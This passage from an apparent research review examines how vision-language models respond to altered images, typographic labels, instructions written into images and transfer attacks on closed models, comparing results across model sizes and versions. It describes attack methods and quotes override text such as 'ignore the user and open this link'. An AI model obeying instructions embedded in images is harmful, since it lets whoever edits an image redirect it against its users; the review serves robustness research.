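This method can fail when a model would answer correctly but in different words. If a model is very likely to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", all four options are improbable as replies, and their ranking may depend on their length or wording. The team attributes the 32B model's low accuracy to the scoring method and doesn't rely on that model's results.

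They rule out numerical precision as the cause because every model ran in the same half-precision format, but a format that suits a small model can cause errors in a larger one with bigger internal values. Letting the 32B model write its answer, and running it once in a different format, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The Gemma accuracies are also doubtful. The table above gives 47.0% for the 4B model, but the paper's counts of right and wrong answers imply 23%, slightly below chance. On MMMU, the counts imply that the 4B and 12B models both answered 214 of 847 questions correctly, or 25%. The flip rates could still be right, because they don't depend on which option is correct. But the claim that the 12B model is more accurate but less stable needs reliable accuracy figures.

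### Many of the changed answers were corrections

A flip can turn a wrong answer into a right one. For Qwen3-VL-2B, corrections nearly cancelled out the new errors:

| Change to the image | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shifts | 694 | 618 | −0.3 |
| Rotations | 390 | 262 | −1.8 |
| Text overlays | 685 | 881 | +1.9 |
| All 24 versions | 2,821 | 2,690 | −0.2 |

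The text overlays changed the most answers and also raised accuracy, which is a result of the test's design. All three overlays named wrong options when the model's first answer was right, but one of them named the right option when its first answer was wrong.

The model gave up a right answer in 10.7% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 22%. If it had followed every correct overlay, it would have made corrections in 33% of cases, so it may have accepted about two-thirds of them. Wani and colleagues instead take the gap between 22% and 33%, along with the 10.7% figure, as signs that the model mostly resists overlays. The model seems to have followed the text mainly when it was unsure and the suggested option was plausible.

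However, correct hints can't explain why the 4B model flipped more than the 2B model. The 4B model got more questions right to begin with, so it received fewer correct hints.

The team's explanation is that larger models have sharper but more fragile decision boundaries. They base this on the finding that new errors and corrections both generally become more common as models grow. However, a model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores the image. If it always chose the first option, it would never flip. The smallest model in the study, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, flipped least of all, but it answered 33.0% of questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the increase in flips with size may therefore come from models starting to use the image. The 7B version was 23 points more accurate, and its flip rate for text overlays was only 1.1 points higher.

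That can't be the whole story for Qwen3-VL, because the 2B model was already far above guessing. A more direct test would use the margin, which the team defines as

margin = log P(chosen option) − log P(strongest alternative)

An answer flips when the altered image changes this gap by more than the margin. The 4B model's answers could flip more often because its margins are smaller, because the same alteration changes its scores more, or because it reads the overlaid text better and follows it. Only the second explanation would mean a sharper boundary in the team's sense. Comparing margins and score changes at each model size, separately for shifts and text, would show which explanation is right.

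### Internal drift

Wani and colleagues also looked for instability that doesn't show up in the answers. They recorded the list of numbers that the language model's last layer produces, at five points in the prompt and the answer, and measured how far an alteration moved it:

drift = 1 − cos(e(x), e(x′))

where e(x) is the list for the original image and e(x′) the list for the altered one. To judge whether a drift was large, they compared it with the distance between unrelated images. They summarised the comparison with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their typical spread. A value near zero means that an alteration moves the model's internal state about as far as a completely different picture would.

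In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting an image sideways moved the model's internal state 4% of the distance between unrelated images (d = −3.88), while overlaying text moved it 78% of that distance (d = −0.34). The team concludes that a model can keep its answer even when its internal state moves to a region normally occupied by other images.

The 78% is hard to interpret because it is averaged over the model's free-form answer. If the overlay led the model to write "B" instead of "a red bus", the measure would change because the words did. Wani's team acknowledges this and bases its conclusions on other measuring points. At the end of a multiple-choice prompt, before the model writes anything, the difference is still clear but much less dramatic, with a cosine similarity of 0.918 under text overlays and 0.995 under shifts.

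Drift grew with model size in Gemma 3. At the end of an open question, the drift caused by text overlays rose from 0.043 in the 4B model to 0.082 in the 12B model. In the freely written answers, it rose from 0.042 to 0.066, but unrelated images were also further apart in the larger model. As a share of the distance between unrelated images, the drift barely changed, going from 18% to 21%.

Drift also isn't necessarily a fault. An overlay adds readable words to the picture, and a model that detects them has to represent them even if they rightly don't affect its answer. Small shifts are a better test because they add no information, and they caused little drift in any of these models.

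### Lost accuracy in four families

Saxena and colleagues measured accuracy instead of flips. They tested 11 models with 49 kinds of change, most of them at three strengths, making 133 settings in total. Nine models answered directly, and two were versions that reason at length first. Besides MMMU-Pro, they used 869 questions from MMBench, a general test on which models depend much more on the image. The average visual gain, the part of the score that comes from the image, was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

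The table covers the three model families with more than one size. Relative error is short for relative corruption error, the share of the visual gain that a change removes, averaged over all settings. The "changed" columns give the share of answers that moved between right and wrong in either direction, which is approximate because it is calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | MMBench, clean (%) | Relative error (%) | Changed (%) | MMMU-Pro, clean (%) | Relative error (%) | Changed (%) |
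|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 31.5 | −6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 35.2 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 40.7 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 37.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 41.0 | 16.5 | 5.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 42.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 31.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
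| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 31.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

On MMBench, relative error falls with size in InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, but the improvements are tiny. Molmo2's relative error fell from 5.5 to 4.4, which reduced its average accuracy loss from about 2.4 points to 2.1, or by two or three questions out of 869. InternVL3.5's average loss fell from about 3.5 points to 2.7. Its 8B model lost nearly as many points as its 4B model, so most of the fall in its relative error between those sizes came from a larger visual gain, which rose from 44.9 to 50.8 points.

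For Qwen3-VL, the direction depends on how one counts parameters. Saxena's team fitted a line to each family's accuracy losses against the logarithm of model size, and found that Qwen3-VL improved slightly with size on MMBench. They used the 30B model's total size. Counting only the 3 billion parameters it uses per token would make it the smallest of the three, and the line would then slope the other way. (Each line rests on two or three models, so the perfect fit reported for Molmo2 is just a line through two points.)

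On MMMU-Pro, relative error rises steeply with size in Qwen3-VL, partly because the 4B model gains so little from the images that half a point of accuracy counts as 7%. The share of right answers that became wrong rises less steeply, from about 7.5% for the 4B model to just over 10% for both the 8B and the 30B. Neither of the other families shows a rise from its smallest model to its largest.

The worst cases are more relevant to deliberate attacks, because an attacker would choose the most harmful setting. Larger size gave no protection in the worst case on MMBench. Of the 133 settings, strong upsampling, a resizing operation, was the most harmful for every model. From smallest to largest, the Qwen3-VL models lost 26.3, 30.2 and 29.4 points, the InternVL3.5 models lost 30.5, 31.7 and 29.4, and the Molmo2 models lost 33.1 and 33.9.

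How bad a change looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how much it harms a model. Across the nine models, mild glass blur, which distorts fine detail, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that changes to spatial structure are especially harmful because vision encoders process images as a grid of small squares. Mild glass blur harmed the largest Qwen3-VL model slightly less than the smallest (5.6 points versus 7.0), and the difference was similar for Molmo2.

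### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The choice of measure explains a large part of the difference. Over all 24 versions of the SEEDBench images, Qwen3-VL-2B changed 7.9% of its answers but lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, so it looks unstable by Wani's measure but almost unaffected by lost accuracy.

That is probably not the only difference, because counting changed answers in Saxena's data does not show that larger models are less stable. The "changed" columns stay between 4% and 7%, and no family gets steadily worse with size on either test. These columns leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, but those would have to follow a very different pattern to alter the result.

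Both studies tested Qwen3-VL at 4B and 8B, and both got unexpected results. Wani warns against larger models, but in Wani's tests the 8B model was more stable than the 4B on both SEEDBench and MMMU. In Saxena's tests, the 8B model had the higher relative error on both MMBench and MMMU-Pro.

The questions differ too. These models get about 90% of MMBench questions right, and probably answer many of them by a margin too wide for a small change to overcome. They make far more mistakes on SEEDBench and MMMU, where more of their answers are likely to have narrow margins. Wani's overlays also suggest a specific answer, always different from the one the model first gave. Saxena's tests also include overlaid text, which rarely appears among the most harmful changes.

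Model size is a poor guide to how well a model handles blurred, shifted or rotated pictures, because the differences between sizes are small and inconsistent. Larger models usually give more correct answers on the changed pictures because they gave more on the originals.

### A false label beside the object

Misleading text differs from ordinary image changes because it can do harm only if the model reads it. Using readable words this way is called a typographic attack. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". They asked each model to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, they covered the writing with the colour of the note and asked again.

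| Model | Writing covered (%) | False label visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes typographic attacks less effective. This is true of the largest model in each family, but robustness doesn't improve steadily with size. LLaVA-1.6 does no better at 13B than at 7B, and Gemma 3 does worse at 12B than at 4B. The same jump at the largest size appears on two older collections of these attacks, so it isn't specific to the photographs in this study.

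The Gemma comparison is better evidence than the LLaVA-1.6 one. Each family uses the same vision encoder at all three sizes, so Gemma's improvement from 12B to 27B must come from the language model or from differences in training. LLaVA-1.6 34B, however, uses Yi as its language model instead of Vicuna, so its better result could come from Yi's other qualities. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than both LLaVA-1.6 34B and Gemma 3 27B, so size alone doesn't guarantee a better result.

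The size of the vision encoder made no noticeable difference to accuracy among 99 CLIP-style models tested on their own. The test checked whether the features of each photograph were closer to the name of the object or to the written word. Accuracy depended much more on training data. Versions of the same ViT-B/16 encoder trained on different data scored from 39.7% to 91.8%.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced part of the weakness to particular attention heads in CLIP encoders. An attention head gathers information from different squares of the image into one output. For a given feature, they scored the influence of each square as

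influence = A × (V − F)

where A is the attention the head pays to the square, V is the strength of the feature there, and F is its weighted average over all squares. Heads in which the squares with writing have the most influence are the likely culprits. Switching these heads off made several vision-language models more accurate on questions about images with misleading text. Some of the confusion between a word and a thing therefore arises before the language model receives any features.

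Even so, a better encoder didn't help when Westerhoff's team built a model around it. They chose a CLIP-style encoder of the same size as LLaVA's usual one. By itself, it scored 74.8% on the labelled photographs, compared with 33.9% for the usual encoder. They then used it to train a new version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, closely following the original recipe. The new version scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. It also did worse when the writing was covered, so the labels lowered the two models' scores by similar amounts, 44 and 42 points. The team tried only one language model and didn't tune the training. Against pixel attacks, by contrast, replacing the encoder with a robust one was the most effective defence.

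### Written instructions

Text in an image can falsely label an object, as with a note that reads "taxi", or it can give the model instructions. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, added a white margin above each of 500 pictures and wrote an instruction there to ignore the user's request and do a different task. They counted an attack as successful when the model did only the new task and did it correctly.

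The more capable models were easier to redirect. The attack worked on GPT-4V in 15.8% of cases, Gemini in 6.6%, InstructBLIP in 1.8%, BLIP-2 in 1.4% and LLaVA-1.5 in 0.6%. The attack's success rate had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' accuracy at reading text of a similar length, but with only five models this falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The scoring counted a switch to the new task only if the model got that task right, which tends to raise the rates for more capable models. But counting wrong answers too makes little difference. GPT-4V switched entirely to the new task in 17.0% of cases and LLaVA-1.5 in 0.8%. The models all date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

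Telling GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image cut the attack success rate to 1.8%. But when Westerhoff and colleagues told their models not to be fooled by typographic attacks, which put misleading labels in the image, the results hardly changed.

### How both results can be true

Misleading text has to pass two stages:

chance of being misled = P(model reads the text) × P(model acts on it, once read)

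Larger or more capable models can be better at reading misleading text but less likely to follow it. Kimura's instructions averaged 134 characters, which the weaker models often couldn't read, so better reading made the attack more effective. Even small models can easily read a single word on a sticky note. In LLaVA-1.6, scores on standard reading tests rise only slightly between the 13B and 34B versions (from 66.9% to 69.3% on TextVQA), while accuracy beside a false label rises by 27 points. Most of that gain must come from disregarding the label better, since the smaller model could already read it.

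The content of the text also matters. A note that reads "taxi" is no reason to doubt that the object next to it is a clock, and nearly every model recognised the object when the writing was covered. "Answer is B" is a hint about the question itself, and Wani's models received it on questions they often got wrong. Following a hint when unsure isn't obviously a mistake, but it lets anyone who can write on the image influence the answer.

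The two studies may not conflict. Both tested Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B, and both found the 12B model easier to mislead than the 4B. The improvement in *SCAM* appears only at 27B and 34B. Wani's team tested one model of about that size, Qwen3-VL-32B, but the scoring problem makes its result unusable.

Gemma 3 would be a good choice for testing whether larger models cope better with misleading text, since its 4B, 12B and 27B versions use the same image encoder. Researchers could photograph each object three times, with a note reading "taxi", "The answer is taxi" or "Ignore the question and say taxi", and include some objects that are hard to recognise. They should also ask each model to copy out the note, to distinguish models that resisted the text from models that couldn't read it.

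## Are more capable models more robust?

A more capable model is not automatically harder to attack. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which alters an image so that a closed model describes a different image. It succeeded on 95% of images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and on 29% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran M-Attack on much newer models from the same companies. The success rate fell to 40% for GPT-6 Astra but rose to 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

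### What "not automatically" means

The claim is that if model B beats model A on ordinary benchmarks, we can't conclude from this alone that B will also score higher when both are attacked with the same access and perturbation budget. Someone has to run the attack to find out.

Capability could still help on average, and a very capable model could also be very robust. The claim doesn't mean that capable models are more fragile, and it applies to the model itself, not to a product with other defences around it. Directly attacking many models with different encoders would refute the claim if clean scores predicted robust scores with few exceptions.

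Capability also has to be considered separately from size. On REVAL's unaltered images, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B scored 14 points higher than the older InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, although it has little more than half as many parameters. So even if a larger language model doesn't improve robustness, a more capable vision-language model might.

### Why capability might help, and why it might not

There are good reasons to expect more capable models to be somewhat more robust. A more capable model has usually learned from more varied images, so it may recognise an object by several features and still identify it correctly when one of them is disturbed. Its developer has probably also spent more on safety training, and may screen images before they reach the model.

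Safety training is likely to help most with prompt injection, where an image contains instructions such as "ignore the user and open this link". A developer can train a model not to obey text in images. This training helps little when altered pixels make a model mistake a dog for a bridge, because there is no instruction to refuse. A low success rate for prompt injection in a developer's own tests is therefore weak evidence that the model resists pixel attacks.

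The main argument against greater capability improving robustness is that ordinary training doesn't reward good behaviour in the worst case. It widens the margin between the right answer and the strongest alternative, since a confident right answer has a lower loss, but it doesn't directly penalise a margin that changes steeply with each pixel value.

For example, suppose an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce a model's margin by 2.7. An older model with a margin of 2 then gives a wrong answer, while a newer one with a margin of 4 still answers correctly. But if the newer model's margin changes twice as steeply, the same attacker can reduce it by 5.4, and the newer model also gives a wrong answer. Greater capability therefore helps only if the margin grows faster than its steepness, and benchmark scores on unaltered images don't measure the steepness.

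### A correlation from 14 models

In B-AVIBench, Zhang and colleagues found that clean scores correlated with robustness at 0.51 for decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the model's answers, and at 0.42 for the bias questions. The correlations for image corruptions and text attacks were weaker.

A correlation of 0.51 sounds substantial, but it comes from only 14 open models. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

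z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.51/0.49) = 0.563

standard error of z = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√11 = 0.302

95% interval for z = 0.563 ± 1.96 × 0.302 = −0.029 to 1.155

Converting the two ends back to correlations gives an interval from −0.03 to 0.82. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong positive one. They make a strong negative relationship unlikely, which counts against the idea that more capable models are generally easier to break this way. With 14 models, the interval for the bias questions is wider, from −0.14 to 0.78.

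If the correlation had stayed the same, two more models would have been just enough to exclude zero, but estimating it to within 0.1 would take about 200 models. Even 200 may be too few, because that figure assumes the models are independent, and several of these share an encoder, a language model or a training recipe.

Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.51 means that differences in clean score account for about a quarter of the variation in robustness (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Zhang's team also notes that the squared correlations are low, and concludes that a model's ability to understand images and text may not be closely related to its resistance to attack.

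Some of the correlation between capability and robustness may come from how answers are scored. A decision-based attack succeeds when the answer's score reaches zero. On tasks with graded scores, such as extracting information from a document, a very good answer must lose more points to reach zero than a barely adequate one. The better model could therefore appear more robust even if the same perturbation damaged both models' answers equally.

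### Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-1.5

Fox and colleagues compared two open models and concluded that models that score higher on benchmarks aren't necessarily more robust. Llama 3.2 Vision had much lower clean accuracy than LLaVA-1.5-13B but lost fewer points under the largest perturbations. The table shows accuracy on 500 VQAv2 questions under untargeted PGD, and the share of its clean score each model lost.

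| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B (%) | Share lost | Llama 3.2 Vision (%) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | – | 42.8 | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 8% | 36.2 | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 10% | 33.0 | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 12% | 36.2 | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 23% | 37.4 | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 41% | 31.4 | 25% |

(Llama's clean accuracy in the last run was 41.6%, because the team had to restart it with a new sample of questions.)

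At 8/255, the budget most other studies use, Llama lost more points than LLaVA (9.8 against 8.4) and a larger share of its clean score. It lost slightly fewer points than LLaVA at 2/255 (6.6 against 7.0) and clearly fewer from 16/255 upwards, but it lost a smaller share of its clean score only at the two largest budgets. At 128/255, an attacker can change each pixel value by half its range, which anyone would notice.

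The attack also seems to have been weak. LLaVA-1.5-13B kept 79.0% accuracy at 8/255, whereas Bhagwatkar's team brought a similar model with the same language model down to 34.5% with 100 PGD steps. Fox's team used between 5 and 30 steps, in half precision. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, which could not happen with a thorough attack. At 255/255 an attacker can replace the image with any other, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. The loss in the paper's attack formula depends on the image and the question but not on a correct answer, so the attack may not have pushed the models away from the right answers at all.

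Llama's clean score is also a problem. Meta reports 75.2% on VQAv2, while Fox and colleagues measured 42.8%, which they think mostly reflects their setup, such as the prompt format. LLaVA's 87.4% may be too high, because the scoring accepts any answer that matches or merely contains one of the human answers. The 45-point gap between the models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in capability.

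The models also differ in size, architecture and training. Llama has a larger vision encoder (ViT-H instead of ViT-L) and a smaller language model (8 billion parameters instead of 13 billion). LLaVA feeds converted image features into its language model alongside the words, while Llama brings in image information through separate cross-attention layers. Llama was trained on billions of image-text pairs and LLaVA on far fewer, though LLaVA was explicitly trained to answer questions. Fox's team suggests that the way the vision encoder connects to the language model and the amount of training data may explain Llama's flatter results, but an attack that doesn't get stronger with a larger budget would produce the same pattern.

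### The same attack on successive closed models

Nobody outside the companies can compute gradients for GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the published tests use targeted transfer attacks. The attacker takes two photographs, say of a dog and a bridge, and alters the dog picture until several public encoders represent it much like the bridge. A closed model then describes the altered dog picture and the real bridge picture in one sentence each. Another language model rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and a high enough rating counts as a success. All the success rates below are for a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

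The original M-Attack study used 100 pairs of images and counted a rating above 0.3 as a success. Zhao and colleagues followed the same protocol. Both studies also counted how many hand-written keywords for the target image, such as "kid" or "cake", appeared in the model's description. This measure doesn't rely on a similarity threshold.

| Model | Tested in | M-Attack success (%) | At least one keyword (%) | All keywords (%) |
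|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 95 | 82 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 40 | 51 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 29 | 31 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 37 | 30 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | 85 | 91 | 30 |

The rise for Claude appears on every measure. For OpenAI's models, the improvement is large on the first two measures but small on the strictest, where 100 images are too few to distinguish 13% from 10%. The judging model changed between the studies, and keyword matching seems to have become somewhat more lenient. AttackVLM, an older attack that almost never works, matched at least one keyword on 4 to 9% of images with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in 2025, and on 13 to 17% with the newer models. This increase is far too small to explain a rise from 31% to 91%.

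Attack success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In the 2025 study, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 95% at 16/255, 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. On Claude 3.5, it was 29%, 5% and 1% at the same budgets. Zhao and colleagues found that every attack they tried at 4/255 remained weak against the GPT-6 models.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares older and newer model versions, using 1,000 image pairs and a stricter threshold of 0.5. It introduces PRAF-Attack and also tests earlier attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate on the older version, then on the newer one.

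| Attack | GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 2.5 → 3.1 (%) | Claude 4.6 → 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1 → 23.0 | 44.2 → 27.9 | 44.2 → 52.7 |
| MPCAttack | 87.9 → 38.3 | 72.9 → 62.5 | 67.1 → 72.4 |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5 → 60.8 | 81.3 → 70.2 | 69.2 → 76.5 |

Newer versions of GPT and Gemini were harder to attack than older ones, but the newer version of Claude was easier to attack, whichever attack the researchers used. They conclude that updating a model doesn't necessarily make it more robust. Claude's increased vulnerability might partly come from comparing different tiers, if "4.6" was the mid-sized Sonnet model and "4.7" the more capable Opus.

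There is some evidence that more capable models may be slightly easier to fool. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and the less capable Sonnet 4.6 on the same 1,000 pairs. Their attack succeeded on 76.8% of images with Opus and 72.9% with Sonnet, and three earlier attacks also did slightly better on Opus.

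In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues published results for a longer series of models, again with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. IAU-FOA is their attack, and M-Attack-V2 is the improved version of M-Attack that Zhao's team developed.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 (%) | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
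|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The rates go up and down between versions. GPT-5.5 was easier to attack than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol was harder than either. Opus 5 was harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every change was in the same direction under all three attacks, so these are probably real differences between the models, although a gap of under about 4 points could be chance.

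OpenAI's small models fit the pattern of more capable models being more robust. *On Success and Simplicity* reports that GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini resisted transferred attacks better than GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Newer attacks cancel much of the gain

Success rates depend on the attack at least as much as on the model. In Jia and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4, the original M-Attack succeeded on 21.9% of images and IAU-FOA on 67.2%. IAU-FOA's rate is close to the 68.1% that M-Attack reached on GPT-4o under the same threshold. Someone who tested GPT-5.4 only with M-Attack, which dates from 2025, would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had solved most of the problem.

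The attack's success also depends on which public encoders the attacker uses. When Zhao and colleagues added two more to the set they used to build their images, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the rate was already 97%, it rose to 99%.

The measurements agree well when the conditions match. Three teams ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, and found success rates of 21.9%, 23.0% and 23.4%. Results from small samples tend to be higher. On 100 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% across six closed models, compared with 75.0% for the same models on 1,000 pairs. GPT-4o's 95% in 2025 came from 100 pairs and a lower threshold, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 23.0%.

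### Is it capability or the encoder?

A new version of a closed model may differ from the last in its vision encoder, image resizing, training data or filters, and companies rarely say which. Since these attacks depend on how closely the target's encoder resembles the public ones, a drop in the success rate could come from an unusual encoder in an otherwise ordinary model.

Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, allows a better test because it comes in several sizes with the same vision encoder design. The 72B version is considerably more capable than the 7B, but attacks succeeded about equally often on both. IAU-FOA succeeded on 82.1% of images with the 7B model and 82.3% with the 72B, and PRAF-Attack succeeded on 86.0% and 85.9%. Since a much better language model made almost no difference, the differences in attack success between closed models seem to have more to do with how they process images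 than with general capability.

In the newer Qwen3-VL family, the larger model was slightly more robust. The attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded on 80.6% of images with the 8B model and 77.6% with the 32B model. The gap was wider for M-Attack, whose success rate was 59.6% with the 8B model and 52.6% with the 32B model.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, was the hardest model to attack in Yuan's study. The attack succeeded on 28.0% of images with Gemma and on at least 44.5% with every closed model, including the newest. Gemma's result looks a little odd, though, because four weak attacks had measured success rates of 9 to 16% on Gemma but at most 2% on the other open models. Perhaps Gemma's descriptions of unrelated pictures resembled one another enough for the judge to count some as matches. If so, the attack's real success rate on Gemma was lower than 28.0%.

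All these rates are for targeted attacks, so a model with a low rate may still describe many of the altered pictures wrongly.

### The model and the filters around it

When researchers test a closed model over the internet, they test everything between the upload and the reply. A company could lower an attack's success rate without changing the model by processing images before the model receives them.

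Jia's team tried this with six closed models. The table gives average success rates on 100 pairs, with a few of the methods they tested. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and DISCO is a network trained to remove adversarial changes.

| Processing | M-Attack-V2 (%) | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
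| Median filter | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

The median filter alone nearly halved M-Attack-V2's success rate. This drop is comparable to some of the differences between generations of GPT, and it required no improvement in the models. Such filtering also removes fine detail that an honest user may need, such as small print. The researchers did not design their images to get past any particular filter, so an attacker who knew about the filter could probably do better.

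Filters that reject images raise a similar problem. If a model fails on a share m of attacked images, and a filter independently catches a share f of them, then

failures that reach the user = m × (1 − f)

Suppose an old model fails on 60% of attacked images and its filter catches 80%, so 12% get through. The new model fails on 75%, but a better filter catches 90%, so only 7.5% get through. The product is safer even though the new model is easier to fool. Anyone who runs the model without a filter is worse off with the new one.

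Attackers can also target filters. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens images and text for Llama 3.2 Vision. PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%. They also describe a 2023 study in which altered images got past the face and toxicity detectors of Google's Bard chatbot.

To separate the two effects, a developer would have to publish results for the same attacks with the filters on and off. The results without filters are the relevant ones for judging whether more capable models are more robust, while those with filters matter more to customers, as long as the attacker in the test knew about the filters.

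### When a safety benchmark measures capability

A robustness benchmark can also show steady progress because models are becoming more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined this problem across AI safety research by combining models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capabilities score and comparing it with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. The title refers to the risk that developers will present gains in capability as progress in safety.

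Static adversarial robustness, meaning performance on a fixed set of difficult inputs, was highly correlated with capability, while dynamic robustness, where the attack adapts to the model under test, had a relatively low correlation. This makes sense because more capable models do better on difficult benchmarks, including fixed sets of adversarial inputs. An adaptive attacker instead looks for the weaknesses that the new model still has.

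B-AVIBench seems to show the opposite. Robustness to its corruptions, which are the same for every model, correlated less with clean scores than robustness to its decision-based attacks, which adapt to each model's answers. But the corruption score is the share of its clean score that a model keeps, which removes much of a capable model's advantage. The raw score on corrupted images would probably follow capability much more closely. With only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

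Most transfer tests on closed models fall between static and dynamic, because every model receives the same images but researchers keep making new images with stronger attacks. M-Attack succeeds against GPT-5.4 23.0% of the time and PRAF-Attack 60.8%, so an older set of images can make a newer model look much more robust than it is. A benchmark meant to track robustness over several years therefore needs new attacks for each generation of models, and it should also run them on the older models.

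## Does more reasoning before answering make a model more robust?

More reasoning seems to help a little, but much less than a robust vision encoder does. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a set of attacked images from 38.0% to 44.5%. Replacing its encoder with FARE raised accuracy to 56.0% without any reasoning. Attacks designed to defeat the reasoning, which these were not, can remove most of its benefit.

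### Same weights, more computation

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, rather than to train. Each token it writes requires another pass through the language model, so a model that writes out its reasoning first uses more compute. The simplest way to make a model do this is a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks it to reason before it answers.

Budget forcing gives more control over the length of the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that cuts the reasoning off at a set number of tokens and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning sooner, the program adds the word "Wait" and lets it continue.

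The weights don't change, so differences in size, encoder or training can't explain the result, as they could if two models were compared. However, reasoning often improves answers about unaltered images too, so a higher robust score may only mean that the model is better at the task.

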